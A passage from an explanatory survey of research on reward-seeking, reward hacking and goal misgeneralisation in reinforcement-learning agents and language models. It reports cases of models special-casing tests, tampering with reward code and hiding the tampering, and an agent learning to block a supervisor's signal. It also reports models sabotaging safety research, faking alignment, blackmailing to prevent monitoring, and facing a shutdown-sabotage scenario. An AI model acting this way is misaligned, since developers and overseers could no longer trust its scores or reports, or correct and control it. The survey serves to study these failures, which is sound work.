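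Some researchers explain habits without any stored estimate of reward. In *Habits Without Values* (2019), Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig propose that an action becomes habitual through repetition alone, while a separate system plans towards goals. This fits another result from the two-step game, where players tended to repeat their last choice whether or not it had been rewarded. Anne Collins argued in 2025 that working memory and such habits can also explain the results of a learning task, which researchers had attributed to model-free values.

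Alternatively, people may plan whole sequences of actions and carry them out without reconsidering each step. A player who has won with A followed by a particular second symbol might repeat the pair, which would look like model-free learning. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* reports experiments that separate the two explanations and finds evidence for both. The evidence for model-free values in people is therefore weaker than the 61 per cent figure suggests, but some remains.

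### What the human case shows about seeking reward

Turner, Herd and Byrnes all appeal to human behaviour. Herd thinks people pursue reward, though badly, while Turner and Byrnes think people mostly pursue things they have learned to value.

Most of these experiments can't distinguish between the two views, because they test whether people and animals use a model, not what they use it for. A player in the two-step game might be planning for money or for the reward signal that money produces. A rat that stops pressing a lever for spoiled pellets might be avoiding the bad taste or the low reward that comes with it.

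The salt experiment comes closer to separating them, because the reward value of salt had changed while the learned value of the lever that predicted it had not. The rats' behaviour followed the new reward value. This counts against the idea that past reward alone determines what an animal wants. But the rats wanted the lever, and nothing suggests that they wanted dopamine activity for its own sake.

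The comparison with AI is also inexact. In a training algorithm, the reward is a number that engineers can read separately from the agent's predictions. The signal in the striatum reflects the difference between reward and expectations that planning has helped to form, so it isn't clear which part of the brain's activity corresponds to that reward number. The experiments do support the view that one animal can act partly from habit, partly from learned values and partly from a fresh judgement of what it needs. Better planning changes the balance between these, but the experiments don't show that it makes the animal pursue reward itself.

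### The two-step game for artificial agents

In *Prefrontal Cortex as a Meta-Reinforcement Learning System* (2018), Jane Wang and colleagues gave a version of the two-step game to a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next in its internal activity. They trained it over many games with a model-free algorithm, and its inputs included its last action and reward. Then they froze its parameters, so the algorithm could no longer change it. The network still adjusted its choices from round to round in the pattern expected of a planner.

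This was an early sign that model-free training can produce behaviour that looks model-based. But it doesn't prove that the network was planning, because a short rule reproduces the planner's choices in the table above. The rule is to choose the symbol that usually leads to the winning screen after a win, and to choose the other symbol after a loss. A network that has played thousands of games could store this rule as a habit. Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan warned in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (2015) that well-practised animals could do something similar. Experiments that edit a network's internal plans, like those on Sokoban players, give stronger evidence of planning.

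Wang's network needed its last reward as an input to infer which choice was currently best, but a network can use reward as evidence in this way without having reward as a goal.

Language models have played the game as text. Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz reported in *Using Cognitive Psychology to Understand GPT-3* (2023) that GPT-3 showed signs of model-based learning. They and their colleagues later created Centaur by further training a version of Meta's Llama on more than 10 million choices people made in psychology experiments. In results published in 2025, the players Centaur simulated ranged from purely model-free to purely model-based, as human players do.

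Neither result provides much evidence about what reinforcement learning does to a language model. GPT-3's training data may have included descriptions of the two-step game, and Centaur was trained to predict human choices. The choices alone are not enough to tell whether a planner's pattern comes from prior knowledge of the game, from copying people or from comparing predicted consequences.

### When someone overrides the agent

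An internal model should matter more when a person interferes with the agent's actions. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021), Eric Langlois and Tom Everitt analysed cases where an agent carries out a different action from the one its policy chose, for example because a supervisor stepped in. They showed that, in the long run, some common learning algorithms ignore such changes, while others try to varying degrees to avoid the ones that reduce reward.

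Suppose a robot can get a reward of 10 by crossing a wet floor or 6 by going around it. When a supervisor is watching, they turn the robot back as soon as it tries to cross, and it gets 0. The robot could also block the supervisor's signal and then cross, for a total reward of 9. It tried all three options before supervision began and learned the reward for each.

When an attempt to cross fails, a Q-learner that records the action it carried out updates its value for turning back, not its value for crossing. Its value for crossing stays at 10, so it keeps trying to cross and never blocks the signal. An algorithm that scores each policy by the reward it collects learns to block the signal, because blocking earns 9, while going around earns 6 and trying to cross earns 0. A Q-learner that records the action it chose also learns to block the signal, because its value for crossing falls to 0.

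None of these learners has a model of the supervisor, so an agent can learn to evade control without one. But such an agent has to try blocking the signal before it can learn that blocking brings more reward, whereas a planner whose model includes the supervisor can predict this. If the model leaves the supervisor out, the planner will keep trying to cross, like the Q-learner that ignores interruptions. A planner's response to oversight therefore depends on what its model covers as well as on what it values.

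### When the model is wrong

A planner that compares many plans also tends to pick ones that its model overestimates, even if the model's errors average zero. Suppose 100 plans are all worth 5, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 7.5 on average, but the chosen plan will be worth only 5.

The survey *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) lists this kind of exploitation among the main reasons why policies trained on learned models do badly. It also gives a bound on the gap between predicted and actual return. The bound grows with the model's errors and with the difference between the current policy and the one that collected the model's data. As a policy improves, it may therefore move into situations where the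 model had little data to learn from.

Small errors also matter more over long periods. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, sets out a standard result:

| predicted return − true return | ≤ Vₘₐₓ / (1 − γ) × e

Vₘₐₓ is the largest possible return, and e is the average error in the model's probabilities for the next state, in the situations the policy meets. If e is 0.01 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the predicted return can be wrong by at most 10 per cent of Vₘₐₓ. With γ at 0.99, which makes the agent look about ten times as far ahead, the limit rises to 100 per cent, so it no longer rules out any error.

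In theory, model-free methods are no better than model-based ones, and the errors of some popular model-free methods can grow with the square of the time horizon. Jiang suggests that learned models do worse in practice because developers train them on the wrong measure of error. Many models predict a single next state, and training reduces its distance from the real one. A predicted state can be close to the real one and still be impossible, such as a rat halfway inside a wall. Predictions that start from an impossible state may be worthless. Training on distance works better when nearby states also have similar values.

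Training a model to predict only reward avoids this problem but can cause another. Jiang analyses a simplified version of the training objective behind MuZero. Suppose a corridor leads at random to one of two rooms. In one room, the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives none. In the other, the rewards are reversed. An agent that looks around before choosing a lever can always get the reward.

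A false model might predict that the corridor always leads to a third room, where both levers give a reward of 0.5. Its reward predictions are always off by 0.5, so its average squared error is 0.25. If the recorded actions were random, the correct model predicts the wrong room half the time, and its average squared error is 0.5. Training on reward predictions would therefore select the false model, and a planner using it would assign no value to looking around. The example depends on chance in the environment, but Jiang shows that even without chance this objective can require an exponentially large amount of data.

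### A better model can make a worse agent

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. The model is trained to be accurate, but the planner uses it to maximise reward, and success at one does not guarantee success at the other. They trained 1,000 models for balancing a pole on a moving cart and 2,400 for a simulated running robot. On data covering the whole range of situations, they found no clear relationship between a model's accuracy and the reward its planner earned.

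The researchers then deliberately altered one of the pole-balancing models, with which the planner had earned a reward of 176. They adjusted only the model's last layer, about 1 per cent of its parameters. This reduced the reward to 98 while slightly improving the model's accuracy score on its test data. The planner and its goal stayed the same, but a few changed predictions at important moments were enough to make it fail.

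The researchers got better results from small amounts of data by giving more weight to accuracy near the best course of action. This required knowing the best course in advance, which a learner usually doesn't. Wei and colleagues group later remedies into four families:

- Some correct for data that came from a different policy or from the model itself.
- Some derive the objectives for the model and the policy from a single problem of probabilistic inference.
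- Some look for a model that gives the same values as the real world, even if it describes the world differently.
- Some make planning part of the network, so that training can adjust the model and the policy towards the same objective.

A model trained to match values can leave out irrelevant detail, but the reward determines which details are irrelevant. If a robot's reward ignores broken vases, its model doesn't have to predict them. If the model leaves them out, the robot's designers can't use it to check whether a plan would break any, and neither can the robot if its goals later change.

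### Learning from imagined rewards

Dyna-style agents run a different risk because they train on data generated by their models. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) tested one such agent, MBPO, which adds simulated steps to a model-free algorithm called SAC. MBPO did better than SAC across six robot tasks in OpenAI Gym, a common set of test environments. But on six of 15 tasks from another set, the DeepMind Control Suite, which uses the same physics software, MBPO never improved on a random policy, although SAC learned all six without the simulated data.

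A second Dyna-style agent showed the same pattern, which suggests that the problem wasn't specific to MBPO. But DreamerV3, which also learns from imagined experience, performs very well on the DeepMind tasks. Large prediction errors were part of the problem. In the Gym tasks, MBPO's errors settled well below 25 per cent of the size of the correct answer, while in two of the failed tasks they stayed above 100 per cent.

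In *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2026), Barkley and Fridovich-Keil traced the failures to two design choices. One was that MBPO's model predicts the next state and the reward together. In these tasks the reward was so small in comparison that training did little to improve the reward predictions. When a simulated humanoid had to stand up, the model predicted rewards near zero even when the real rewards were much higher. Since most of the training data was simulated, these predictions outweighed the real rewards. For example, if 95 per cent of the examples carry a reward of 0 and the rest carry 0.8, the average is 0.04.

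Here the agent failed to pursue good outcomes that its model underrated, which is the reverse of exploiting an overrated plan. It had received the correct reward from the environment, but the model's false predictions influenced its policy more than that reward did.

The other design choice, predicting the change in state instead of the new state, made the simulated steps unreliable in these tasks. The researchers put rewards and states on the same scale and had the model predict the new state directly. With both changes, MBPO beat SAC on five of the seven tasks they studied and still did well in Gym, but neither change was enough by itself. Much of the gap between the two sets of tasks, which they had called fundamental in 2025, turned out to depend on how the model learned to predict.

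## Whether policies inherit the errors in their reward

A planner can fail because its model is wrong, but an agent can also fail by doing exactly what a wrong reward favours. Suppose a camera scores a cleaning robot but can't see behind the sofa. If the robot learns to push trash there, it earns full reward while the room is still dirty. This is reward hacking, and the robot has inherited the error in its reward because training rewarded behaviour that exploited it.

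In goal misgeneralisation, the reward may be correct. Suppose the camera sees the whole room, but all the trash in training is drinks cans. The robot may learn to collect cans and later drive past a newspaper on the floor, even though binning it would earn the same reward.

The robot's score under the programmed reward distinguishes the two failures. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) points out that an agent exploiting a wrong reward scores highly on it, whereas an agent whose goal has misgeneralised scores poorly. The remedies also differ, since designers can correct a camera's blind spot, but the can collector already has the right reward and needs more varied training.

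### When a reward can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition in 2022. They compare the true reward, which scores what the designers want, with the proxy reward that the designers program. Let T(π) and P(π) be the expected returns of a policy π under the true reward and the proxy. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

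P(π) < P(π′) and T(π) > T(π′)

A change from π to π′ then looks like an improvement but makes things worse.

Suppose the owner of a house wants the attic, bedroom and kitchen clean, and values each at 1. One proxy pays only for the attic, and another pays for the attic and the bedroom. Three policies are enough to show the difference:

| Rooms the robot cleans | True reward | Proxy that pays for the attic | Proxy that pays for the attic and bedroom |
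|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The attic proxy is hackable because it ranks the first policy above the second, while the owner prefers the second. The other proxy also leaves out a room, but it never reverses the owner's order for any combination of rooms. It only adds some ties to that order and breaks others.

Small differences in value can decide whether a proxy is safe. Suppose the proxy gives a reward of 1 for each of the three rooms cleaned. If the owner values a clean attic at 1, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 2, the proxy and the owner's values form an unhackable pair. If the kitchen is worth 3, the pair is hackable, because the owner prefers a clean kitchen to the other two rooms, worth 2.5 together, but the proxy gives 2 for those rooms and only 1 for the kitchen.

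These safe cases also depend on the robot making definite choices, whereas a neural network usually gives each action a probability. Suppose one policy cleans the attic 60 per cent of the time and does nothing else, while another cleans the attic 50 per cent of the time and always cleans the kitchen. The proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom gives the first policy 0.6 and the second 0.5, but their true rewards are 0.6 and 1.5. The proxy therefore ranks the worse policy higher, so it is hackable even though it was unhackable when the robot made only definite choices.

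Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If an agent can use any mixture of action probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards ranks all policies equally. Considering only policies with close to the highest proxy reward doesn't remove the problem.

However, a hackable reward does not necessarily lead to hacking, because the definition counts every reversal, including ones that training will never reach. In Skalse and colleagues' example, the existence of a policy that solves climate change would make a dishwashing robot's reward hackable, but the robot is very unlikely to discover that policy while learning to wash dishes. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds that when training keeps increasing a proxy, the true reward falls with high probability across a wide range of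 environments and pairs of rewards.

### The robot and the blind spot

The definition also doesn't specify how an agent learns, which affects when the agent starts to exploit an error. Suppose the camera's program gives a reward of 10 when the floor looks clean, minus 1 for each step the robot took. The robot gets 6 for putting a piece of trash in the bin, which takes four steps, and 9 for pushing it behind the sofa, which takes one.

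A Q-learning robot that has always put trash in the bin values binning at 6 and hiding at 0. With a learning rate of 0.5, accidentally pushing trash behind the sofa once raises the value of hiding to 4.5. A second accident raises it to 6.75, and from then on the robot hides trash. If such accidents happen once in 100 attempts, the robot inherits the error in its reward after about 200 attempts. If they never happen, the error doesn't affect the robot.

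A planner that predicts both where the trash will go and what the camera will show can compare 6 with 9 before hiding anything, so it pushes the first piece behind the sofa.

Byrnes's planner may have just as much information about the blind spot, but it ranks outcomes by learned values. If it predicts a reward of 10 for binned trash and 0 for trash behind the sofa, it values hiding at −1, after a penalty of 1 for the step, and keeps binning. Two accidents raise the predicted reward for hiding to 7.5, which makes hiding worth 6.5 after the same penalty.

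| Learner | Before any accident | After two accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learner | Bins trash | Hides trash |
| Planner that predicts the camera's score | Hides trash | Hides trash |
| Planner that uses learned values | Bins trash | Hides trash |

Planning therefore makes an agent exploit the error sooner only if it predicts how the grader will score the result. After the accidents, all three robots behave the same way, so hiding trash isn't evidence that a robot wants reward.

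Accidents of this kind also become more likely as an agent gains skill. In one of the robot tasks from Opryshko and colleagues, a simulated sensor failure gave a four-legged robot a false bonus when it moved forward fast while making hard contact. Random movements were unlikely to trigger the bonus, but a learner that had become good at running did trigger it.

### The agent that ran right

In the best-known demonstration of goal misgeneralisation, from 2021, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

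The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had learned to go right, which had always led to the reward and was apparently easier to learn than finding coins.

A second game shows that the stand-in need not match the reward perfectly. The agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and in training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Every reward in training had required picking up a key first, and the agent seems to have learned to pursue keys for their own sake.

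Both results favour Turner's and Byrnes's expectation that agents pursue what accompanied reward. They also fit Mallen's view, since seeking the coin and running right earned the same reward in training. They are weaker evidence about Gwern's view, because the CoinRun agent had no built-in planner and the new levels gave it no information about how the game calculated its reward.

Langosco and colleagues also examined what the agent's value function had learned. They trained the agent with PPO, which trains a policy alongside a value function that helps compute the policy's updates. The values were highest at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers replaced the end wall with one the agent could pass through, the values were highest just before the wall. But the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there, so the policy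 and the value function had learned different proxies for the coin. Byrnes's planner acts on its value function, but a policy trained by PPO doesn't, so researchers can't simply read the policy's aims from the values.

More varied training largely fixed the problem. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that the agent learned to collect the coin anywhere if it could appear anywhere in the last 20 per cent of a level during training. In a maze, by contrast, Langosco and colleagues' agent kept heading for the corner where it usually found cheese unless the cheese could appear over quite a large area during training.

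A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), found that the coin had little influence on the original agent's behaviour. The agent collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent, and the small difference could have come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava. The study also trained an agent that kept learning in the new levels without reward, and this agent would turn back for the coin. That remedy requires access to the new situation before the agent has to perform in it, so the designers of a robot that has encountered only cans would have to realise in advance that newspapers matter.

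### What more capable agents do with a wrong reward

Unlike CoinRun, which had a correct reward, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) used nine deliberately incorrect proxy rewards. Pan and colleagues trained agents on each one in simulations of traffic, an epidemic and blood sugar control, and in the Atari game Riverraid, and measured the true reward separately.

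In one traffic simulation, the agent controls a car joining a highway. The designers want short journeys, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Suppose there are 19 cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the last car joins, everyone slows to 25 metres per second. If it stops on the ramp, the others continue at 30, and the average speed is 19 × 30 / 20 = 28.5. Stopping therefore earns more reward, but the stopped car never finishes its journey. In the experiment, small networks learned to merge, while larger ones learned to stop.

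Pan and colleagues varied the number of parameters in the agents' networks by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, depending on the simulation. As the networks grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. In four of those cases it fell abruptly at a certain size as the agent's behaviour changed qualitatively, so someone extrapolating from smaller networks would not have predicted the drop. Other kinds of capability had similar effects. In Riverraid, longer training at first increased both the proxy and true rewards, then lowered the true reward. In the traffic simulation, the true reward was lower when the agent could control its acceleration more finely.

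Some proxy rewards did no harm. One rewarded the Riverraid agent for surviving as long as possible with as few shots as possible. Larger networks flew better, so they passed more checkpoints and raised the true score. But some agents found a bug, which the researchers had not planted, that kept the plane safely at the start of the level.

Checking whether each proxy rose and fell with the true reward would not have revealed the bad proxies either, because the two were positively correlated in most cases, including several where the agent exploited the difference between them. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. Each detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one task, where guessing would score 50.

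These results support Gwern's claim that stronger optimisation brings an agent closer to maximising the reward as programmed, including its errors. They don't show that the agents worked out how the reward was calculated. The algorithms were model-free, and the researchers trained a new policy at each size, so no single agent learned to merge and then worked out a higher-scoring alternative. Ordinary reinforcement of higher-scoring behaviour, as Turner describes it, would explain the results equally well.

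The pattern has since appeared in language models, whose reward may come from human ratings, another AI's judgements or a program that runs tests. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), high scores correlate with real quality early in training, but superficial features later dominate the score. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tracked both the training reward and the true reward on a task where models could cheat. In two small Qwen models, the true reward stopped improving when cheating began, and in two others it fell.

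### Hacking after only honest answers

All these failures can be traced to something that earned reward in training. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, a 2025 experiment that Turner suggested and mentored, tried to produce hacking without rewarding any. It used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and programming problems that each had several tests, one of them wrong. A program could pass every test only by treating the wrong one as a special case, which counted as a hack.

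The researchers first generated answers with a prompt telling the model to pass the tests, even by special-casing, or it would not be rewarded. The model hacked 28 per cent of the time. They then selected honest answers from ten attempts at each problem, filtered out any remaining hacks and checked the examples by hand, which left 146 answers, all with honest programs.

Finally, they fine-tuned the model on these answers. When they kept the original instruction, the model hacked less afterwards, as one would expect, but when they removed the instruction, it hacked more than it had before training. The new problems were of the same kind as the training problems, so neither a wrong reward nor an unfamiliar situation explains the increase.

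The explanation probably lies in the reasoning before the answers. Half of the reasoning passages mentioned test cases, 32 per cent stated an intention to pass them, and 20 per cent pointed out that one was wrong. With the instruction removed, training taught the model to reason about the tests without being asked.

Training on honest examples could increase hacking by making a model consider it more often. Suppose a model considers special-casing in 10 per cent of its attempts and goes ahead in half of those, so it hacks 5 per cent of the time. If, after training on honest answers, it considers special-casing in 50 per cent of attempts but goes ahead in only 20 per cent of those, its hack rate rises to 0.5 × 0.2 = 10 per cent. If it had considered special-casing in 90 per cent of attempts both before and after training, the same drop in how often it goes ahead would have cut its hack rate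 from 45 to 18 per cent.

This may explain what happened when the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same answers. Without the instruction, hacking increased in GPT-4o but decreased in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked frequently before the training. In every model, removing the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it.

Turner takes the experiment as support for his view that training strengthens the computations behind an action as well as the action. A commenter replied that it tests the narrower claim that training on a written line of reasoning makes that reasoning more likely. The update might do this through internal computations other than those that first produced the reasoning. In 2022, Turner had himself withdrawn the general claim about computations.

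The researchers also used supervised fine-tuning on selected answers, which is simpler than the reinforcement learning that developers use. Commenters suggested training on the programs without the reasoning, and the researchers agreed that this would be a valuable test. They don't think the mechanism explains why today's leading models hack. Still, their result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a policy's faults must come from faults in its reward, and it supports the first of the four positions more directly than any other experiment here.

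### From flattery to tampering

A policy that has learned one hack might also learn to exploit rewards more generally. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained an Anthropic language model on a series of tasks with exploitable rewards. The model could score well on early tasks by flattering users or agreeing with their politics, and on later ones by altering the checklist that determined its score. The last task, which the researchers kept out of training, gave the model access to a copy of the code that set its reward.

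The model changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those it also altered the tests that might have revealed the change. A model trained only to be helpful never changed its reward in 100,000 trials. Retraining the first model not to flatter users made it tamper less often but did not stop the tampering completely.

This is evidence that mild hacks can generalise to reward tampering, and gives some support to the second position. But the rate was only about one in 730, far below the 70 per cent that Turner says would prove him wrong. The model might also have extended a habit of editing whatever file affects its score, without valuing reward itself. In Mallen's terms, it could be a kludge with an unusually broad habit rather than a reward-seeker.

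More recent studies agree that models that learn to hack on one task also hack on others, but differ on how far this spreads. In *Countdown-Code*, models that had learned to cheat on number puzzles also cheated on two sets of programming problems, although less often on the harder set. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* trained models to exploit some of 26 kinds of flawed grader in programming tasks and tested them on others. Qwen models exploited the unfamiliar flaws more often only when the researchers explicitly asked them to hack, while OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models did so whether or not they were asked. The Qwen models might therefore have learned how to hack without becoming much more inclined to do it.

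### How training describes the hack

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) examines what else a model learns when it learns to hack its reward. The researchers gave an Anthropic model information about possible hacks, either in its prompt or in synthetic documents added to its training text. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in exploitable programming environments that Anthropic had used to train real products.

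The model learned to hack, and it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to help with code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases like this, where training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many other kinds.

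The researchers then repeated the training with an inoculation prompt, which described hacking as acceptable in this setting. The model still hacked almost every time it could, but its other misaligned behaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The two runs used the same flawed reward function and differed only in how hacking was described.

One explanation is that models learn from human text to associate cheating with dishonesty and ill will. Rewarding a model for what it understands as cheating may then strengthen those traits too, but if the prompt allows the hack, the model can carry it out simply by following instructions. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) provides some support for this explanation. The paper identifies a pattern of activity that accompanies hacking in programming tasks. Adding this pattern to a model's network while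 the model wrote short stories made it less honest and made it lie more. Subtracting the pattern had a weaker, opposite effect.

The result favours the first and fourth positions because it shows that one reward function can produce very different policies, even when all of them hack the reward. It supports the second position less, because the model's sabotage and cooperation with malicious users did not earn reward, so a desire for reward alone would not explain them.

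In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced both halves of the result with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and told the model about two ways to cheat. They averaged ten measures of misaligned behaviour, such as whether the model would use blackmail to stop its developers from installing a monitoring system. Models that learned to hack became clearly more misaligned, while models trained with an inoculation prompt scored about the same as those that had never learned to hack.

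They mainly wanted to find out whether a model could be protected in the same way in advance. Before reinforcement learning, they trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. By every measure they tried, the model came to believe this. It described hacking favourably, defended it in debate and approved of its own hacks.

But after learning to hack, the model trained on the documents was more misaligned than a model that had not been trained on them. Its training runs scored from 0.37 to 0.55 for misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to hack without the documents or an inoculation prompt. One of the ten measures had already worsened before reinforcement learning began, but the difference remained when the researchers excluded that measure.

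Documents of this kind can affect what a model learns later. When Jose and Stastny used them to link hacking to particular ethical opinions, models that learned to hack adopted those opinions. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents can create a new association but do not easily replace an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. A model's stated opinion of hacking is therefore a poor guide to what it will learn when it is rewarded for hacking.

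*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, only partly reproduced Anthropic's findings. Open models with between 7 and 120 billion parameters reliably learned to hack their reward, but only some became misaligned, and not consistently across tests. The clearest signs of misalignment came from a scenario in which a model could frame a colleague to expand its own role.

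Inoculation prompting brought no measurable benefit there, and a prompt that asked the model to hack led to the highest average rate of misalignment. A reader commented under the post that this seemed to conflict with Anthropic's result, but that misalignment was rare on most tests and the margins of error were wide. The reply was that the data were indeed too weak to say much about inoculation. The models and environments also differed from Anthropic's, so the study casts doubt on how general the effect is but does not refute the original finding.

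Even when inoculation appears to work, it may leave a problem that ordinary tests don't reveal. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on examples of bad behaviour, such as insecure code or obvious lies, with prompts that made the behaviour acceptable. The models then behaved well on standard questions, but became misaligned when a prompt resembled the one from training, sometimes even if the new prompt was harmless or meant the opposite.

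The same researchers found that mixing bad examples with good ones can have a similar effect. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a dataset in which 20 per cent of the examples contained insecure code and the rest were ordinary helpful answers. The model gave misaligned answers to plain questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time, but 22.3 per cent of the time when asked to format its answers as Python code.

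These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show how much hidden misalignment remained in the models that Anthropic or Jose and Stastny trained. Dubiński and colleagues therefore also tried inoculation with training closer to reinforcement learning, using answers the model generated itself or examples with written reasoning. Both changes generally reduced the hidden misalignment, but neither eliminated it.

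## Whether language models act on what they believe the grader rewards

A model that cheats on its tests might do so to get a high score, or only out of a habit of editing test files. In the maze, changing only what the agent knew about its reward was enough to distinguish between explanations like these. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, ran a similar test on language models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They changed what models believed about their grader, gave them no reward for acting on the new belief, and measured how far their behaviour followed it.

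They use "reward-seeking" more broadly than most researchers, since the grader can be the scorer in a test or a monitor that watches a model in everyday use, as well as the program that computes reward in training. But the model must have some notion of a grader, which excludes an agent that learned to circle endlessly in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, hitting targets for points instead of finishing the race.

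### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The researchers used Synthetic Document Finetuning to teach the model about the grader's preference. This method trains a model on invented articles, memos and papers written as though some claim were true. The model learns the claim by predicting text, as it did in pretraining, so the prompt in the later test does not need to mention it. The researchers did not simply state the preference in the prompt because a capable model may disbelieve such a statement or take it for a test.

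The claims were about minor choices in Python style. According to one set of documents, OpenAI's automatic code graders give higher scores to programs that use list comprehensions, a compact one-line way to build lists. According to another, programs that use for-loops, which take several lines, score higher. Other sets covered the choice between single and double quotation marks, and between catching errors and letting the program stop. A model otherwise has little reason to favor one option over the other. For each claim, a language model wrote about 4,600 documents. They described what graders reward and what others want, but never how AI models respond, because a model could simply have imitated those responses.

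A single claim about what graders reward was not enough to identify a reward-seeker, because a model with other goals could act on it too. In an early trial, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional European law requiring list comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, and wrote list comprehensions. Similarly, a model that cares only about its users might assume that they want whatever graders reward, and write list comprehensions to help them.

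The researchers therefore set the grader against someone else. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants comprehensions and users want loops, and a second copy learns the reverse. If G is the grader, D the other authority, f a style and ¬f its opposite, then

grader gap = rate of f (G wants f, D wants ¬f) − rate of f (G wants ¬f, D wants f)

where the rate is the share of programs that use style f. Four imaginary models might use comprehensions at these rates:

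| Model | Grader wants comprehensions, users want loops | Grader wants loops, users want comprehensions | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | 80% | 30% | +50 points |
| Follows users | 30% | 80% | −50 points |
| Follows neither | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| Follows both equally | 55% | 55% | 0 |

The gap measures how much more the grader influences the model than the other authority does, so a model strongly influenced by its grader could still score zero if the other authority influenced it equally. The researchers compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional European law. They included the law as a control, expecting it to have the least influence on a model writing code.

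To average over styles and tasks, they converted each rate p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), before subtracting. The first model's gap is then 1.39 − (−0.85), or about 2.2. On this scale, a rise from 90 to 93 per cent counts about as much as one from 50 to 60, so an effect is still visible when a model already uses a style nearly all the time.

### Checks on models with known aims

Nobody knows in advance whom an ordinary model is trying to please, so the researchers built three models with known aims: one tries to please graders, one users and one OpenAI's leadership. To make each one, they instructed OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to act for one of these authorities in tasks where the authorities disagreed, and kept the attempts in which it did so. They then had the model rewrite its reasoning so that pleasing that authority appeared as its own wish, and trained a copy on the result.

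On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three copies. The copy trained to please graders, for example, favoured them over users by 81 points in its use of comprehensions. But on three other kinds of coding task, the copy trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and although the extra training moved the copy towards users on every kind of task, it did not fully reverse this preference on those three. The method therefore seems better at showing that a model has changed than at showing which authority the model puts first.

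These copies may have learned only a surface pattern from fairly few examples. A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research had trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks, where they learned to edit the files containing their tests. Averaged over the three opponents, the grader gap for comprehensions rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in Redwood's version. In Kimi K2.5, another open model, it rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood already had the impression that the training had affected the Kimi model less deeply. Documents about OpenAI may also have had less effect on a model from another company.

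The documents never mentioned editing tests, and a model that had learned only to edit tests would have no reason to change how it builds lists. The result is therefore evidence that, at least in gpt-oss-120b, learning to hack came with a broader readiness to do what the model believes graders reward.

### The rise during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then studied o3, OpenAI's reasoning model. They took four checkpoints, copies saved at different stages, from a reinforcement learning run that trained for capabilities and included no safety training. From each checkpoint they trained 36 versions, one for each combination of three styles, six pairs of authorities and two directions. They tested these versions on 14 kinds of coding task. Ten involved a fraught situation, such as one where the model could sabotage a script that was about to shut it down, but the researchers scored only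 the style of the code.

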